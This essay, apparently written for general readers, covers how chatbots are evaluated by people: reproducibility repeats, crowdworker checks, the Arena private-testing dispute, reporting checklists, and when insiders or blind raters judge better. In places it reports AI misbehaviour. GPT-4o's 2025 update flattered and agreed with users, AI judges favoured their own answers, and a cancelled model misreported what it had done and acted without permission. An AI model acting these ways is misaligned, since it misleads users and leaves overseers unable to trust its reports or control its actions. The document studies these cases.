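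The project then changed its plan, correcting and standardizing the experiments where necessary before having partner laboratories repeat them. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report eight new repeats of six experiments. They use a coefficient of variation to measure how much a system's scores varied between runs. This is the spread of the scores as a percentage of their average, corrected for the small number of runs. They call a coefficient up to about 10 good, between 10 and 30 medium, and above 30 poor.

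| What raters judged | Did the systems keep their order? | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries in another language | Yes, in all 6 pairs | 1.1 |
| Whether paraphrases kept the meaning | Yes, in all 6 pairs, in both repeats | 4.1 |
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | Yes, in all 3 pairs | 25.9 |
| Whether restyled sentences kept the meaning | In 6 of 15 pairs | 29.9 |
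| Overall quality of summaries from two systems | In one repeat but not the other | 33.9 |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | In 1 of 3 pairs | 58.7 |

None of these experiments is about chatbots, but they use the same kinds of rating. When comparing systems, their ranking usually matters more than their scores. In the readability experiment, the second group of raters judged every system more harshly, but both groups rated the same system best.

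The definitions experiment is more worrying. The original raters found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions, while the new raters found errors in 57%, 51% and 54%. Each study had just two raters, so one person's idea of an error could have changed the result.

In the rounds from 2023 to 2025, ReproHum and related teams repeated 26 measurements. By the project's thresholds, reproducibility was good for 8, medium for 13 and poor for 5. Experiments with more raters and fewer possible answers tended to repeat better. Those in which raters chose between outputs also repeated somewhat better than those in which they scored outputs one at a time, with an average variation of 16 compared with 23. These are only tendencies in a small collection, and several measurements came from the same papers.

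When a repeat contradicts the original, it is hard to know which to believe. Belz and colleagues also had AI models do the rating, and for the definitions, their ratings strongly supported the original result. That is a useful hint, but AI judges have their own biases, and the original raters' individual answers would often help more. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser couldn't reproduce a result about the fluency of generated text in *ReproHum #0927-03*. Their participants were more inclined to prefer one system's response, but the team had neither the original individual answers nor access to the original pool of participants. In another case, the original paper showed its scores only in a bar chart, so the team repeating the study estimated them by counting pixels.

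A successful repeat shows that a result wasn't luck, but not that the design was fair. If raters can see the models' names in both studies, the label effect will be in both results, and the two results may agree closely.

### Running the same study twice

A team can also repeat its own study, which removes the problem of missing information. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) did this in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, using ten chatbots that are now obsolete. Each crowdworker talked to six bots in shuffled order without knowing which was which, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100 on seven statements, such as whether it was fun.

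One of the six chatbots was deliberately bad. It picked replies at random from old conversations and replaced a stretch of words in each with words from somewhere else. The team ran a significance test on each worker's ratings and kept only workers who had clearly rated this bot below the others. Anyone who gives high scores to everything will pass the more usual check, which asks workers to rate something known to be good.

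In the first run, 173 of 249 workers passed (69.5%). In the second, with the same setup, 139 of 248 passed (56%). That drop is larger than chance would usually produce, so the two groups of workers probably differed. Workers who failed took slightly longer per conversation than those who passed, so a rule against unusually fast work would have missed many of them.

The check seems to have separated careful workers from careless ones. Pairs of workers who passed tended to agree about the bots, with correlations most often between 0.6 and 0.7, while agreement between those who failed was close to random. Passing also did not depend on which ordinary bot a worker preferred, so the check could not directly favor one.

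The bots' average scores in the two runs had a correlation of 0.969. This is impressive, but with only ten bots the 95% interval runs from about 0.87 to 0.99. A high correlation is also easier to get when some bots are much better than others, as they were here. Agreement on individual pairs matters more to developers comparing two similar models. When Ji and colleagues tested every pair of bots for a significant difference, 82% of the conclusions were the same in both runs.

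### What if the crowdworker asks a chatbot?

A worker today can paste a conversation into a chatbot and copy its ratings. Checking workers with a deliberately bad bot would not reveal this, since any modern language model can spot random word strings. A worker who did this might even pass the check more reliably than an attentive person.

Blinding doesn't solve this problem either. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, AI judges favored their own answers with the names hidden. Workers who left their choices to ChatGPT could therefore distort a vote just as people who recognise a model do. If a fifth of workers did this and ChatGPT picked the reply from OpenAI's model 70% of the time, a tie would become a 54% win for OpenAI. (The numbers are invented.)

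Conversation partners can also let a chatbot write their messages, which turns the evaluation into one bot talking to another. This could make the bot being tested look better than it is, as many of the simulated customers did in the τ-bench experiments.

It is hard to measure how often workers use AI to rate chatbots for them. Workers who break the rules have little reason to admit it, and software that detects AI writing can't help when a worker's only response is a click on "Model A". Disabling copy and paste makes cheating more tedious, but a worker can still consult a chatbot on a phone.

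A better safeguard would be to have a random sample of participants do the same task in a supervised room. If their choices match those of people working at home, AI use probably isn't distorting the result much. However, detecting a small shift would require a few hundred supervised participants, and people who agree to travel to a laboratory may differ from those who don't.

### Who decides which results the public sees?

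Even with blind and independent raters, a score can mislead if a developer tests many versions of a model and shows the public only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Arena of allowing this. They found 27 private Meta models on the site in the month before the company released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories.

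Private testing can raise a score through luck alone. If a developer tests N equally good versions, the best score will on average be

**true score + c × standard error**

where c depends on N. It is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models would look about 20 points better than it is.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

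Arena replied, correctly, that the first pair's margins of error overlap. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so chance could explain the 17-point gap. But a developer who can choose between two scores can benefit from that chance variation by choosing the higher one. The 38-point gap between the different versions is just large enough to suggest that Arena's voters really did prefer one of them.

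The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. In summarizing their simulation, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points for 20. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated models arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fades as new votes come in.

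Arena's objection to the simulation is fair. A wide spread means the versions really differ in quality, so much of the gain comes from releasing a better model. Arena's claim that the bias "quickly goes to zero" depends on how many new votes arrive. If the winning version keeps its 3,000 old votes and gets 2,000 new ones, with all votes counting equally, an 11-point bias falls to about 6.6.

Singh and colleagues also called private testing an unstated policy that favored a few companies. Arena replied that it had published rules in March 2024 for testing unreleased models, and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But Arena promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier rules hadn't made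 this clear.

One of their disputes is mostly about definitions. Arena complained that the paper put open models' share of the site's data at only 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. In the paper, fully open-source models have 8.9%, and models with downloadable weights but less open licenses have another 29.7%. Together they have 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

The paper's charge about data is harder to settle. Developers receive prompts from the site's users when their models take part, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. The experiment therefore shows that such data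 helps with Arena-style questions, but not how many more human votes a model would win by training on it.

Both sides had something at stake. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site, and they say so in the paper. Arena was defending its own leaderboard.

Neither side disputes that Arena published scores only for models that the public could use. A company could therefore test 27 versions, release one and leave the other 26 scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score and limit each company to about three private versions at a time. Arena planned a milder change. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Publishing the number of versions tested beside each score would be simpler and would let readers estimate how much luck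 might have helped.

### Do reporting standards ask about blinding?

The most relevant standard is CHART, a checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice or summarize medical evidence. Huo, Collins and colleagues developed it with 531 people, including doctors, AI researchers and journal editors, and describe it in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (2025). Six journals published it at the same time, according to the EQUATOR Network, which lists reporting guidelines for health research.

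Under CHART, researchers should report whether the people judging the answers knew which chatbot had written them. They should also report the number and characteristics of the team members who did the judging, every author's conflicts of interest and the role of any funder. Other items cover the model version, the query dates, the prompts and all of the chatbot's output.

A study can meet the blinding item on the CHART checklist without blinding anyone. *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), the companion paper that explains the checklist, gives an invented example of what researchers might write for this item: "Authors were not blinded to the identity of the generative AI-driven chatbot." The paper warns that its examples are not models of good method. A reader who sees that a study followed CHART knows only that the study should report whether anyone was blinded.

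CHART is also less clear about raters' ties than about blinding. Its item on conflicts of interest covers raters who are also authors, as they often are in medicine, but doesn't explicitly cover hired raters who aren't authors. A careful team could still mention a hired rater's ties under rater characteristics.

The gap is wider in language research in general. The 20 details that Mei and colleagues looked for do not include blinding or conflicts of interest, so a paper could report all of them and still leave readers unsure whether the raters knew which model was which. The team separately checked whether authors had acted as raters, and found that they had in 13% of the papers that gave any details about their raters.

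Reporting was poor before the CHART checklist existed. Huo and colleagues reviewed 137 studies of health chatbots from the first year after ChatGPT's release, and fewer than 40% gave basic details such as the date of the queries or the number of prompts. Because those studies predate the checklist, they can't show whether it has helped. Huo and colleagues expect it to help, because reporting improved after earlier guidelines in other areas of medicine.

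Researchers who fill in a checklist about their own experiment may not notice what they left out, because they already know what they did. Belz and colleagues (2023) suggest having someone outside the team fill in a standard form about the experiment and seeing where that person gets stuck.

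## When are informed insiders better judges than blind outsiders?

People who know a chatbot well can be better than outsiders at noticing that something is wrong with it, and OpenAI regretted overruling such people in 2025. Blinding doesn't fix some of outsiders' weaknesses, including a liking for flattery. A company that wants to know whether its customers are happy also has to ask people who know what they are using. But insiders' impressions are a poor way to decide which of two models gives better replies. Much of insiders' advantage comes from experience, which they keep when someone hides the models' names.

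### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

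According to OpenAI, the update had done well on most automated tests before launch, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the in-house experts who do the company's "vibe checks" had said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and later called this the wrong decision.

The user test was unlikely to reveal this fault. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI had just added the same kind of clicks to the model's training signals. A model that has learned to get a thumbs-up by agreeing with people will score well on a test that uses those clicks as a measure.

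The experts were experienced designers of model behavior who knew OpenAI's written rules for its models, which discourage sycophancy. An insider who knows that a model was trained on thumbs-up clicks also knows what to test, such as whether it praises a terrible business plan. An outsider told to chat about anything may never test this.

However, OpenAI's testers don't seem to have found the fault this way. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The public noticed within days. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that many users called the model unusable because it flattered them so excessively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault that a small test missed could quickly become obvious.

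It is also unknown how often the experts feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. Suppose that one update in ten is bad, and that the experts have doubts about 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. (The numbers are invented.) When they have doubts, the chance that the update is bad is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.23.

A company that cancelled every update its experts doubted would lose more than three good ones for each bad one it stopped. The doubts would still be a good reason to test further before launching, because an update that experts doubt is more than twice as likely to have a problem as the average update. The newsletter Interconnects notes that such doubts are hard to act on, because OpenAI had something like hundreds of other signals to check, and a tester who senses that a model is odd can start to doubt their own judgement.

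OpenAI promised to block future launches over a model's behavior, even when user tests looked good. In September 2026 it cancelled a model's release over its behavior. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. The decision may have rested more on measurements than on testers' impressions, so it isn't clear evidence that the company now trusts its experts over its metrics.

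### What blind outsiders get wrong

Hiding a model's name can't stop flattery from affecting ratings, because the flattery is in the replies. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy first, two instructed to be agreeable to different degrees, and one with no special instructions. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version gave the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most agreeable one.

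The team also had 200 people each discuss topics such as the four-day working week with one of the versions. Those who used the accurate version were the least satisfied, with an average rating of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the version with no special instructions. The two agreeable versions did no better than that one, perhaps because it already agreed with users most of the time.

The accuracy scores and the ratings came from different tasks, so these results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions also changed the model's tone, which people may have disliked more than its disagreement. Two other experiments found a similar preference for sycophancy, though. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% higher. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel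 more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

This is a problem for any study that defines reply quality as the average score from blind, disinterested raters. By that definition, a flattering reply can be better than an honest one. A company that wants honest or accurate replies has to ask for ratings of honesty or accuracy from people who can judge them.

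Many raters can't tell when a chatbot's answer is wrong. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) found that participants rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. Expertise may not be enough either, if people read quickly. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), Cecil and Freedman had medical professionals, students and AI researchers look for errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Medical experts then reviewed 834 passages, and on nearly all of them the first readers had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. When an expert confirmed an error, a first reader had marked it only about 17% of the time.

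That figure understates how well the first readers did, because 389 of the passages were included only after GPT-5 flagged a possible error that the readers had missed. Without those and a few others that everyone had missed, the share could be as high as 42%, which is still low. The reviewing experts were also outsiders, recruited through Prolific, so a company can get expertise without using its own staff.

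Experts can also miss problems when they are short of time. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), only one of ten experts checked a system's citations, some of which were wrong, without being asked to. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to reward dense answers with many references, even when those were of doubtful quality.

Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings to AI developers, reviewed 500 votes cast by Arena's public voters and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning reply claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. But someone choosing between two replies by coin toss would disagree with Surge AI half the time, so taken at face value, the 52% means that Arena's voters are no better than chance, which is hard to believe. Surge AI doesn't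 explain how it picked the votes, and it has an interest in making unpaid voters look bad.

Public voters did much better on *BigCodeArena* (2025), a site for comparing models' code. Two experienced programmers rejudged 470 of the comparisons without knowing the models' names. They agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. Visitors to a coding site may know more about programming than most people, but they could also run the code to see whether it worked.

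Experts and ordinary people may disagree because they are judging different things. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Agreement between pairs of experts was typically 0.58 (1 is perfect), while agreement between crowdworkers and experts was 0.33. Crowdworkers gave higher scores than experts on 18 of 21 measures.

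However, some of the people who received the support had also rated it. On six of the nine measures that recipients rated, the crowdworkers' ratings were closer to the recipients' than the experts' were. Kumar and colleagues point out that crowdworkers and recipients may both have been generous. Still, a company that wants to know whether a reply made someone feel better may learn more from crowdworkers, but it should ask experts whether the reply followed good counselling practice.

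Raters also change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply only 68% of the time. Insiders may be just as inconsistent, so this result is not a reason to use them.

### Good replies and a good product

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o. Many users were angry about losing the choice, and one wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks.

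The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show what the average user thought. But they include reactions that a blind test leaves out, because a person comparing two anonymous replies hasn't spent months learning how one model usually responds and can't resent a company for withdrawing it.

Blind comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave close results. Surge AI had 490 paid raters compare the two models in 850 conversations about personal topics, such as sensitive life advice. Raters couldn't identify the models by name or order, but they may have recognized their styles. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties. Without the ties, GPT-4o won about 53% of the votes, with a 95% interval from 49% to 56%. The two models could therefore have been equally good, although Surge AI calls the result a clear preference. Raters noted some sycophancy in 9% of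 GPT-4o's replies and 2% of GPT-5's.

On the informal voting site that VentureBeat described, a slight majority of the people who posted their results preferred GPT-5. The developer had told both models to write short, unformatted replies because they would otherwise have been too easy to tell apart. This made the blinding more effective but may have removed some of the warmth and expansiveness that GPT-4o's fans missed. Neither test is precise enough to show which model gave better replies, but both make a large difference seem unlikely.

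*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. On a 10-point scale, its AI judge gave average empathy scores of 8.73 to GPT-4o and 8.83 to GPT-5-mini, a difference that was not statistically significant. But GPT-5-mini is a smaller model than the one that had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default, and both scores were near the top of the scale, which leaves little room to see a difference. The judge also read replies to prewritten messages, so it couldn't assess a relationship that had developed over months.

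Reply quality differs from product experience, and a study should measure the one it makes claims about. Product experience is how satisfied people are with a named product in ordinary use, including how they feel about its memory of earlier chats, its speed and its maker. Any effect of the product's name is an error when a company compares replies, but it is part of what the company wants to know when it measures product experience.

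To measure product experience, a company could randomly assign willing customers to get the new model or keep the old one, with the names visible. After several weeks, it would ask both groups how satisfied they are. The wait would give initial excitement or anger time to fade. The raters should still be customers, because employees' feelings about the product are unlikely to be typical. If the group with the new model is more satisfied, the company can claim that its customers like the product more, but not that the replies are better.

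### Who should do which job?

Insiders are most useful for finding possible faults, and blind independent raters for testing whether those faults are real and for comparing models.

| Question | Who should answer it | Should they know the model? |
|---|---|---|
| What might be wrong with the new model? | Employees and others who know it well | Yes |
| Is a suspected fault real? | Independent raters with the right expertise | No |
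| Which model gives better replies? | Independent raters | No |
| Are customers happier with the new product? | Customers | Yes |

An expert who felt that the GPT-4o update was off could have spent an afternoon working out why. If the expert suspected that it praised bad ideas, colleagues could have written 50 messages describing unwise plans and collected replies from the old and new versions. Blind raters could then have chosen the reply that gave the more honest opinion of each plan. If raters favored the old version 75% of the time, 29 independent comparisons would usually be enough to detect the difference. At five minutes per comparison and the roughly $20 an hour that Naveed and Fain paid, all 50 would cost about $85.

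This would show that the fault exists, but not how common it is, because the staff chose messages likely to reveal it. To find out how often it occurs, they would need a random sample of ordinary conversations.

The most serious objection to this division of labour is that outside raters are too slow and expensive while a model is still changing. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one update. Surge AI's comparison took 750 hours, which would cost $15,000 at $20 an hour, and repeating it for 40 adjustments would cost $600,000. Simpler questions would take less time, but small adjustments tend to make small differences, which take many comparisons to detect. A true preference of 52%, for example, takes about 4,900.

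The objection is right about individual adjustments, most of which insiders will have to judge. It is much weaker for the finished update, which a company has to test only once. That test is also necessary, because OpenAI believes that several changes that looked beneficial individually may have made GPT-4o sycophantic when combined.

Insiders aren't always faster, either, since developers usually have other work to do. In the study by Finch and colleagues, the crowdworkers rated every conversation, but the three developers couldn't finish in several months.

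When a company can't wait for outsiders, it can blind its own staff. Employees can first explore the new model openly and write down what they suspect, then compare its replies with the old model's under random labels. A simple program can hide the names, which takes almost no time or money. Employees may still recognise the new model's style, so a company that wants to publish the result should have outsiders repeat the comparison.
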